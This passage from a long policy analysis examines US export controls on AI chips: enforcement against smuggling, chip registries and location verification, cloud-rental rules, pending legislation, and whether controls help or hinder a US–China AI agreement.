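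Enforcement can take a long time. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. About a year later, on 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

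By then the case had become a scandal. Earlier that month Huang had admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. It is hard to know whether BIS would have acted in November without the publicity.

How well the penalties deter smuggling depends on the chance of being caught, as with fines for failing to report. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected civil penalty is at most 10% of the chips' value, so a smuggler with a profit margin of 20% would still expect a sizeable profit. The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent for someone in Texas, but it has much less effect on an organiser who never enters the United States.

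### Why visits alone catch few smugglers

Suppose 1,000 foreign companies buy controlled chips and 20 of them divert the chips to China. Officers choose 50 buyers at random and visit them. The chance that they miss all 20 is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (931/981) ≈ 0.35

Officers therefore have about a 65% chance of catching at least one of the 20 smugglers. Each smuggler has only a 5% chance of a visit, so on average officers catch one and the other 19 carry on. BIS could still truthfully report that its inspections usually find at least one smuggler, which would sound like success.

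This assumes that every visit to a diverter uncovers the diversion. If dummy servers or borrowed equipment fool the officers half the time, their chance of catching at least one diverter falls to about 40%, and the average number they catch falls to 0.5.

The number of diverters caught rises only in proportion to the number of visits, so officers would need to visit 500 buyers to catch ten of the 20 on average, even if nobody fooled them. Better information helps much more. Suppose intelligence reports, shipping data and bank records produce a list of 100 suspicious buyers that includes 15 of the 20 diverters. Fifty visits chosen at random from that list would catch 7.5 diverters on average, even though 85 of the companies on it are not diverters and it misses five of the 20.

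Chung wants to get that list by placing about ten intelligence staff inside BIS, drawn from the teams that already track smuggling. They would map shell companies and smuggling routes continuously, so BIS would not have to wait for occasional reports. He thinks the agencies could arrange this through written agreements, without a new law or budget. The Treasury's financial intelligence office could add warnings about suspicious payments. He would also have analysts plan evasion schemes as a Chinese buyer might, so that BIS could close the routes before buyers use them.

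Exporters may worry that spies will read the commercial information they give BIS. Chung proposes keeping companies' compliance reports away from intelligence staff and having inspectors general check the separation. That would reassure some companies, but it would also deny intelligence staff some of the best data on who is buying chips. It would be better to let a few cleared analysts search the reports, provided they record a reason for each search.

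Sellers could also provide better data. IFP wants BIS to ensure that chipmakers know who their customers are, and to collect this information from them. BIS could then notice, without a visit, that a company has ordered thousands of chips but owns no building with enough electricity to run them.

Informants can be the cheapest source of information. If insiders at five of the 20 companies came forward, officers could catch five smugglers in five visits instead of about 250 random ones. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two senators introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Some tips will be false or come from business rivals, so officers would still have to check them. A warehouse worker in Malaysia also has little reason to take a risk for an American law unless the reward is large and BIS can keep the worker's identity secret.

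### The gaps that remain

China has much better access to chips than its own production would give it. IFP attributes this to four routes: sales approved by the US government, smuggling, foreign foundries that make chips for possible Chinese fronts, and cloud rental. The Trump administration has acted on some of these since IFP wrote in August. The foundry and cloud routes both involve companies outside China with Chinese owners or customers, so ownership rules also matter.

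**Foreign subsidiaries.** On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the company is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials denied there had ever been a gap. Whether or not there was one, exporters can no longer claim the rule is unclear.

**Shell companies.** In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by one or more of them. Two months later it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). An ownership rule means BIS doesn't have to list each new shell company separately. But it doesn't cover a firm whose nominal owner is a friend of the listed company, so Chung wants analysts to look for hidden owners.

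Chinese firms could design a chip and have a foreign foundry make it, sometimes through a company in a third country. Under the November rule, many advanced chips are presumed to need a licence unless the designer is officially approved or meets certain conditions, including one on where it is headquartered. Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

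**Rented access.** The White House has said that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model when IFP wrote, on Nvidia's most advanced chips through cloud services in Thailand. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to users from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo.

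Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, these chips would take nearly 16 years to complete a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese company could rent that many chips from each of ten data centres, but the rule adds together centres that are linked to work as one. The company could still use unlinked centres for small experiments or for serving customers. Data centres are also allowed to run Chinese companies' systems for recommending products and posts without counting that use, and an inspector may find it hard to tell such a system from other AI work.

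The rule makes exporters do most of the checking. They must ask a data centre who its customers are and who owns them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre will not answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already in place can also need permission if the data centre changes what it does with them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

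The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thinks these countries present a higher risk of diversion. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips because of the rule. BIS did not write the rule, however. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the White House did not trust the bureau to close the gap itself, or at least did not want to wait for it.

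**Chipmaking equipment.** China can still buy some deep-ultraviolet immersion machines because the controls on them do not cover the whole country. The leading supplier, ASML, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Because ASML is Dutch, closing this gap depends on allies or on American rules that reach foreign companies.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would make parts of this policy law. Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that by 4 December 2026 the party leaders and committee chairs in both chambers had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. None was law yet. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the White House could still seek changes before the final vote.

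| Bill | Gap | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Approved sales; rented access | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote use of advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Require a way to track exported chips or monitor stocks of them |
| Match Act | Chipmaking equipment | Have officials negotiate with allies, then impose controls on foreign suppliers |

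Eastland says the AI Overwatch Act would block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated text that would permanently ban the most advanced chips. The difference matters because a company might maintain a factory plan or a customer relationship through an 18-month ban. If Eastland's description is right, the bill would leave H200-class chips under the present licensing policy, so the most generous approvals of 2026 could happen again.

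Negotiators also softened the Match Act. An earlier version would have stopped foreign suppliers from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one would let them apply for American permission to do so. These machines need regular maintenance, so how readily officials give permission may matter as much as the ban on new sales.

### Cost, feasibility and the industry's objections

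Critics of the bills fear that American companies will lose customers for good. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former member of Congress recalls voting in 1998 to control commercial satellites as if they were weapons. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He expects the same with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

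The satellite case is a fair warning about controls on goods that others can soon make, but it is less clear that chip controls put as many sales at risk. IFP says chips are scarce, and while they are, Nvidia can sell the chips that Chinese buyers are refused to someone else. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. If supply catches up with demand, each lost sale will cost more and the critics' argument will get stronger.

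Compliance costs are a more serious concern. An exporter now has to investigate its customer's customers, and a small cloud company in Jakarta may struggle to prove who ultimately owns each of its customers. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule gives easier treatment to chip designers in many allied countries but not in Israel, where designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. BIS could reduce this burden without opening a loophole by approving known designers quickly and publishing a standard set of customer checks.

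The rule may also punish companies for what they did before it existed. BIS asserts that an older control already covered some data centres whose main remote user was Chinese, and advises companies that broke it to report themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the rule's claims about past arrangements "contestable". Companies that relied on a reasonable reading of an unclear rule can fairly complain. BIS would probably learn more about the rental trade by offering them leniency in exchange for full records than by prosecuting a few of them.

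The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the proposed tracking requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Nvidia belonged to an industry group that made this objection, but on 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are for US government audits. The announcement makes it hard to argue that nothing can be done, although it does not prove that the software will stop a determined smuggler.

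BIS's rules are growing faster than its staff. The November rule gives BIS a reason to check the customers of data centres worldwide, and companies that need a licence by February will be applying at the same time. A dozen officers can visit only a small fraction of these sites. Unless Congress pays for more officers and the intelligence agencies help choose which sites they visit, BIS will depend mainly on exporters to enforce rules that cost them sales.

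## Finding out where the chips are

BIS could choose which sites to visit much better if it had a list of where the chips are supposed to be. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has bought 20,000 AI chips but has only 5 megawatts of electricity. Each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the centre can run about 3,300 of them. The other 16,700 or so may be in a warehouse waiting for power, or they may be in China.

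The government could use the same list to see which companies can train a frontier model. Fifty thousand chips in one place could complete the 87-day training run described earlier. If officials find that a company they have never heard of owns that many, they have good reason to ask what it is doing with them.

### What to put in a chip registry

Marsh wants a registry of powerful AI chips and their owners but does not say where to set the performance threshold, who should file the entries or how to record a sale. Whether the registry would work depends on these choices.

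Total processing performance is the obvious measure for the threshold, because exporters already calculate it for BIS. If the threshold were too high, a company could build a big cluster from unregistered chips. For example, a threshold of 10,000 would exclude Nvidia's H20, but about seven H20s do as much arithmetic as one H200.

The chipmaker could file the first entry, with the serial number, model and buyer. After that, both the seller and the buyer should report each transfer, so that a false report by one of them would not match the other's. Data centres would also report their stock at regular intervals:

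opening stock + chips received − chips sold or scrapped = closing stock

If a company starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sells 500, it should have 11,500. If an inspector counts only 9,000, then 2,500 are missing. If the company says they broke, officials can compare that claim with known failure rates. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that, in a study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Chips that are used more heavily may fail more often, but losing a fifth of them in a year would be hard to explain.

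BIS already has part of this system. Foreign data centres that it has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records for other buyers add up past shipments and do not show what is on site today.

At home, the government could start with a compulsory quarterly survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Abroad, BIS could make registration a condition of new export licences.

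### Following the paperwork and checking the chips

Chipmakers often do not know who ends up with their products. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Dell or from one of many small resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. An auditor can trace a random sample of chips through their export licences, invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies.

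Inspectors can check serial numbers at the data centre, but the Super Micro case shows how a smuggler might prepare for an inspection. Prosecutors allege that the defendants put copied labels and serial-number stickers on the dummy servers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch the machines on and check the identity of whoever shows them round.

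Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate. If a company had secretly moved 10% of its chips, 30 requests would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one of them.

They rate this method as highly effective, but CSET researchers disagree. In an interview by Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET's Jacob Feldgoise explains that the researchers judged five kinds of location check by whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inspections by mail failed on security. CSET seems closer to the truth, because a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler with two days' notice could fetch the chip back. Doing so repeatedly would still be a nuisance, and each trip would risk discovery.

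### Timing a chip's reply

Physical inspections passed CSET's test, and so did one method that needs no visit. It uses a secret key that the manufacturer stores in each chip:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The chip can therefore be no further away than

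distance = 300 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, so the true limit is closer to 1,000 km. Even that usually overstates the distance by a lot, because cables bend, switches add delays and the chip needs time to sign. Without any deliberate delay, a chip 300 km away might take 10 milliseconds to reply, with 3 for travel and 7 for everything else.

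With several servers, officials can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative that uses each server's past measurements to find the location that best fits all the delays. CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

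For export controls, it is mostly enough to know whether a chip is in China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal through a perfectly straight fibre would take 26 milliseconds to go there and back. A chip that answers a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, but one that takes 60 milliseconds could be in either city, because a bad connection also slows replies. If the rules require a fast reply, a smuggler gains little by adding delay.

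However, a smuggler can exploit a generous limit. If officials accepted anything under 40 milliseconds to avoid accusing honest companies with slow connections, a chip in Shenzhen with a good private cable might pass. More servers near where smugglers operate would allow a stricter limit. A smuggler could also break into one of the servers and falsify its measurements.

A smuggler who extracted the key from a chip could send the chip to China and use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer location checks in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. They recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

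The method is at least cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than this method in any of them. But a chip can reply only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method cannot detect a theft on the way to the data centre.

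### Trials in 2025 and 2026

According to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), US authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments that they thought smugglers might divert. This is a cruder way to follow chips in transit, and it stops working once someone finds the device.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that the timing method would take two to four years to develop. Avellar and Grunewald estimate about one year, and note that someone had already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version by December 2025. That version became part of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which the company made generally available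 in May 2026.

Meanwhile, the chip industry was telling Congress that tracking might be impossible. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training and a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Seventeen days later, the company said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use the software.

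Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips by Nvidia's own count, about a ninth of the number that BIS had approved for China alone. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a customer who refuses. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software monitors the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but can confirm a chip's identity by its key only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The Texas smuggling case involved H100s and H200s.

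A smuggler would not install the software, so officials need a list of the chips that should be reporting in order to notice which ones aren't. This is a strong reason to build the registry and the timing system together. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended doing so in 2024.

Some chips can be found through monitoring pages that their owners have left open on the internet. In October 2026 the security firm Lava searched for Nvidia monitoring pages and found 4,724 processors at addresses apparently in China, including 32 of the advanced B300 model, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). More than a thousand were gaming cards, and Lava warned that traffic can pass through a Chinese address while the hardware is somewhere else. Nvidia said the report showed that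 smuggling was "a nonfactor", but the search could not establish this because it found only machines with exposed monitoring pages.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment. The act is one of the three bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence bill.

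The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, and lets it choose among several kinds. An earlier text, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site, timed replies to a trusted server, and certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their own chips. The certificates would spare Microsoft or Amazon a lot of trouble at their foreign data centres, but the department would have to make sure someone checks them.

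Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal expertise, identifies a weakness in the Act in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Act calls for "periodic" inspections, which could mean visits on dates known in advance. A company could then borrow chips for the day. The Commerce Department can fix this in its rules by requiring inspections at short notice.

If the president signed the defence bill in December 2026, the requirement might not begin until December 2027. It would apply to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it might not cover chips already in foreign data centres until companies moved them.

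### Checking who rents the chips

A chip in Malaysia may be where it should be while a company in Beijing uses it remotely to train a model. The cloud provider is best placed to find this out because it has the customer's name and records of their payments and usage.

A serious check starts with the customer's registration documents and its ultimate owners. The provider then searches company records for links to restricted firms and asks whether the order makes sense for that customer. For example, renting 5,000 chips at $3 per chip per hour costs about $131 million a year, so a furniture importer with sales of $20 million is unlikely to be renting them for itself. The provider should repeat the check if the customer's use grows, because a customer could open a small account that looks honest and expand it later.

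In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, including a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models, but had not finished them when Biden left office. Trump's November 2026 rule puts the duty on exporters instead.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that independent auditors could also examine how much computing capacity a provider gives each customer. This would catch a provider that ignores its own records, but not a customer that splits its orders between several providers. A government office that received reports from all the providers could add up each customer's orders.

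### Detecting data centres from outside

Large data centres are difficult to hide because nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. Analysts can find their cooling equipment and power lines in satellite photographs, and infrared images can show whether the equipment is running. Planning permits and electricity contracts also help. Epoch AI estimates the size of large sites from photographs of their cooling equipment.

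Heat is a poor guide to how much computing a site does. Suppose analysts estimate from its heat that a building uses 100 megawatts. It could hold about 67,000 H200 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, or 48,000 of the newer B200s at about 2.1 kilowatts each. The B200s would together do about 60% more computing. The building could also be half empty, or full of ordinary servers not used for AI.

Small sites are much harder to find. According to an estimate in Feldgoise's interview, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In groups of 500, these would fill 900 sites, each using 0.75 megawatts, which is less power than many factories use. Scattered chips are hard to use for a large training run, but they can still run finished models or small experiments.

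Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages, informants and the sales records of companies that make cooling equipment. IFP wants them to develop ways to monitor compute without another government's cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald give a good reason to look beyond the sites a country declares. In the 1980s, international inspectors concentrated on Iraq's known nuclear facilities and missed its secret weapons programme.

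A finished model can also provide evidence of which chips a company used. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...*, a research group called UnemploymentLabs found traces of Blackwell chips in the published weights of several Chinese models. Training starts from random weights, and a chip splits the work of generating them among its processing units. Hopper chips have 132 of these units and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so they leave different patterns in the weights. The patterns do not show where the chips were or whether the developer rented them lawfully, but they can reveal that a company used chips that appear in no record.

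### How much has been found

In 2025 Epoch AI and its collaborators published a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimated covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. About 75% of the performance in the dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, but the dataset may understate China's share because Chinese companies have become more secretive. If these proportions are roughly right, a compulsory US survey would cover most of the world's large AI clusters.

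Marsh thinks intelligence agencies could find a high proportion of the rest, but he does not give a figure. He may well be right about the largest sites. Estimates of smuggled chips are much less certain. Feldgoise says that known smuggling schemes give only a minimum, and that nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of the total remains hidden. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total could be 200,000 or a million.

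The table shows why officials would need several methods at once.

| Method | Small or scattered sites | Chips bought before the registry | Chips made in China | False entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Often stop at a reseller | Only if sellers kept the records | Missing | Forged papers |
| Timed replies | Work if the chips are online | Work best on recent models | Missing | A stolen key |
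| Physical inspections | Too many sites to visit | Covered | Need China's consent | Dummy servers |
| Cloud customer checks | Cover rented chips only | Covered | Cover foreign clouds at most | Front companies |
| Satellites, power and heat | Easily missed | Covered | Covered at large sites | Disguised buildings |

Chips bought before the registry began will matter less with time. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and every new chip was registered, the older chips would make up at most an eighth of the total after three years. Officials could shrink the unregistered share faster by promising not to punish honest late declarations.

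The gap for Chinese chips is growing because Huawei ships more AI chips each year, and none of them would appear in an American registry or respond to an American server. Satellites can find the large data centres that use them, but these chips generally do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, so an analyst who assumed Nvidia hardware would overestimate a site's computing power. Counting the chips accurately would require China's help.

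### Privacy, security and buyers' trust

A cloud company may not want Nvidia or the US government to know where all its chips are and how heavily it uses them. Fleet Intelligence collects data on power and temperature as well as location, which is more than BIS needs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a better arrangement, in which the chip measures its own distance from a server and reports only that it is in a permitted area. This would require chips that are better protected against tampering. Until they exist, Nvidia could at least keep location reports separate from the other data it collects.

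The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features would give attackers a new way into the chips. Lava's findings lend this some support. The exposed pages came from a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool, in which Lava also found a serious flaw that let a stranger crash the monitoring. Nvidia has since fixed the flaw. But a location check only has to receive a number, sign it and send it back. Engineers can keep a function this small separate from the rest of the chip and let outsiders test it before anyone has to use it.

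Some buyers fear that a chip that reports its location could also let Washington switch it off. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied the claims. In CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill reply that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause they quote says only that the act may not be read as requiring a kill switch, which would not stop a company from adding one. Congress could reassure buyers by banning kill switches outright.

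Honest buyers might accept the checks if they got something in return. Richard Rudometkin, who sells servers in Malaysia for an American company, worries that the new export rules are "vilifying an entire region". But he says in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if promising to do so helped customers get their chips approved. BIS could offer faster licences to data centres that register their chips and allow the checks.

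## Whether chip controls help or hinder an agreement

Many supporters of export controls hope that a chip shortage will lead the Chinese government, and not only individual buyers, to accept conditions. It might agree to limits on AI to get more chips or to stop falling further behind. Opponents think controls make China less willing to negotiate and the United States less interested in trying. The dispute is largely about how the two countries' leaders would react.

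### The case for controls

A lead over China could give American companies time for safety work. If the best American model were 18 months ahead of the best Chinese one, American developers could spend a year testing and correcting their models and still be six months ahead. With a lead of three months, they could spend only a few weeks.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies in both countries to skip safety tests and makes governments afraid to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025.

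But a lead over China doesn't put any one American company ahead of the others. If Anthropic stopped for a year, OpenAI and Google would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. The extra time helps only if American companies slow down together, and Anthropic writes much more about gaining the lead than about how those companies would coordinate a slowdown.

The other argument for controls, which Wiblin makes in *The Congress that could decide AI*, is that stronger controls would improve the American bargaining position if the United States ever wanted an AI treaty with China. Anthropic likewise thinks talks on safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. IFP recommends both tighter controls and talks with China, so it evidently sees no conflict between them.

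Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it competes with Chinese developers, many of which give their models away. Its proposals would reduce those developers' computing power, make distillation clearly illegal and promote American AI abroad. Nvidia has an equally obvious interest on the other side because it wants to sell chips to China.

### The case against controls

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, argues that chip controls push China to replace American chips with its own. It also argues that the controls block cooperation on safety, because no worldwide rules can work without China and American blacklists make it harder for Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences.

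The article's most serious warning is about war. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. The US or China might also attack the other's data centres. The author wants a US–China channel for discussing AGI and suggests building confidence by relaxing controls on hardware for running finished models.

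Chinese officials describe the controls as hostile. The day after the United States announced its November 2026 rule on rented chips, China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes an official who called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". These protests are weak evidence on whether the controls help or hinder an agreement, because China would object to any control that hurt it, including one that gave it a reason to bargain.

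Marsh worries more about the American reaction. A longer lead would leave the United States better off if talks fail, so it may become less willing to sign an agreement. If the United States badly wants a deal and China is stalling, he thinks a longer American lead might persuade China to negotiate. But if both countries already want a deal, making the race safer for the United States could remove its reason to compromise. He does not know which situation is closer to the truth.

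### A bargaining example

Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total to the two countries, in units that combine safety, money and power. If they keep racing, the United States gets 30 and China gets 20. Neither will accept less than it would get without a deal, which leaves

100 − (30 + 20) = 50

for them to share. Controls change what each country gets without a deal. The last column assumes that the two countries split the remainder equally.

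| | US without a deal | China without a deal | Left to share | US total under a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| Controls that hurt China a good deal | 45 | 10 | 45 | 67.5 |
| Controls that mainly help the US | 55 | 18 | 27 | 68.5 |

With controls that hurt China a good deal, the United States can demand up to 90, compared with 80 without controls, and the two countries have 45 left to share instead of 50. With controls that mainly help the United States, only 27 is left. A deal is still possible in theory, but it has drawbacks, because inspectors see secrets and leaders have to overcome opponents at home. If these drawbacks took away 30, the two countries would still gain 20 from a deal without controls and 15 with the first kind. With the second kind they would lose 3, so they would not sign.

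Controls shrink the amount left to share whenever they help the United States more than they hurt China. In a purely zero-sum race, the American gain would equal the Chinese loss, so controls would change only how much each country got.

Controls can still make a deal possible if one side can offer only a limited amount. Suppose Congress would reject any agreement that gave China more than 15. Without controls, China would refuse, because it gets 20 by racing. It would accept 15 if controls cut that 20 to 10, but not if they cut it only to 18.

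Which case applies depends on how much China's AI industry needs American chips, how much the United States would gain from a longer lead, and whether the United States would relax the controls in return for an agreement. If it would not, China could not escape the controls by signing. China might still want a deal to stop the United States from getting further ahead, but a deal that froze both countries' models at their present level would also keep China in second place.

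### Distrust, war and time

These numbers don't include the effect of distrust, which makes an agreement worth less. If fear of cheating reduced the total from 100 to 80, the amounts left to share would fall from 50, 45 and 27 to 30, 25 and 7. Controls could add to the distrust, both because China may doubt the promises of a government that keeps tightening its rules and because controls encourage smuggling.

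If chip controls raised the risk of war in the absence of a deal, they would make a deal more attractive, but they would also make war more likely before anyone signed one. Suppose they raised the chance of war by 5 percentage points, and each country would lose 100 in a war. Each would then expect 5 less from racing, so the two would have 10 more to share if they made a deal.

The figures also change over time. If China learns to make enough good chips, it will have less to fear from a failure of talks, and the United States would do better to bargain early. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas gives a reason to expect the opposite. He thinks China can gather enough chips to match the largest current American training runs, which he puts at about 100,000 chips. But he expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030, and smuggled, modified and Chinese-made chips would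 then no longer be enough. On that view, controls will hurt China more in a few years than they do now.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

One way to measure the gap is to find when an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese model. If a Chinese model released in June matches an American one from the previous November, the gap is seven months. Unreleased models and tuning to the test can distort the result.

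In May 2026 Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months", relying on estimates that it called uncertain. The lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore one that Anthropic hopes the United States will reach.

Anthropic argues that the small gap does not prove the controls have failed, because Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. There is some support for this, such as the White House's claim about how Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3. But the argument may be impossible to test if a large gap is taken to show that the controls work and a small one that they need tightening. The supply of chips is a better test of the controls than the size of the gap.

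### China's chip production

Estimates of the American advantage vary a lot, partly because they measure different things:

- CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, or roughly three to one. This counts weak and strong chips equally and leaves out smuggled and rented ones.
- Chung, in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, says that the United States has about ten times as many advanced AI chips as China.
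- An analysis cited by Anthropic compares the published plans of Huawei and Nvidia. Measured by total processing performance, Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

Even in the CSIS count, nearly three-fifths of China's chips were Nvidia models designed for the Chinese market. Huawei had made the rest.

Huawei has since moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The 2% estimate may therefore be too low, but an earlier launch may not mean more chips. The same article describes production bottlenecks, and Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of its current Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components.

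Huawei also estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has verified this independently, and that Huawei plans no large exports because it cannot meet demand at home. American rules make it easier to outsell Nvidia in China by keeping its best products out, and a high market share does not show that Chinese developers have enough chips.

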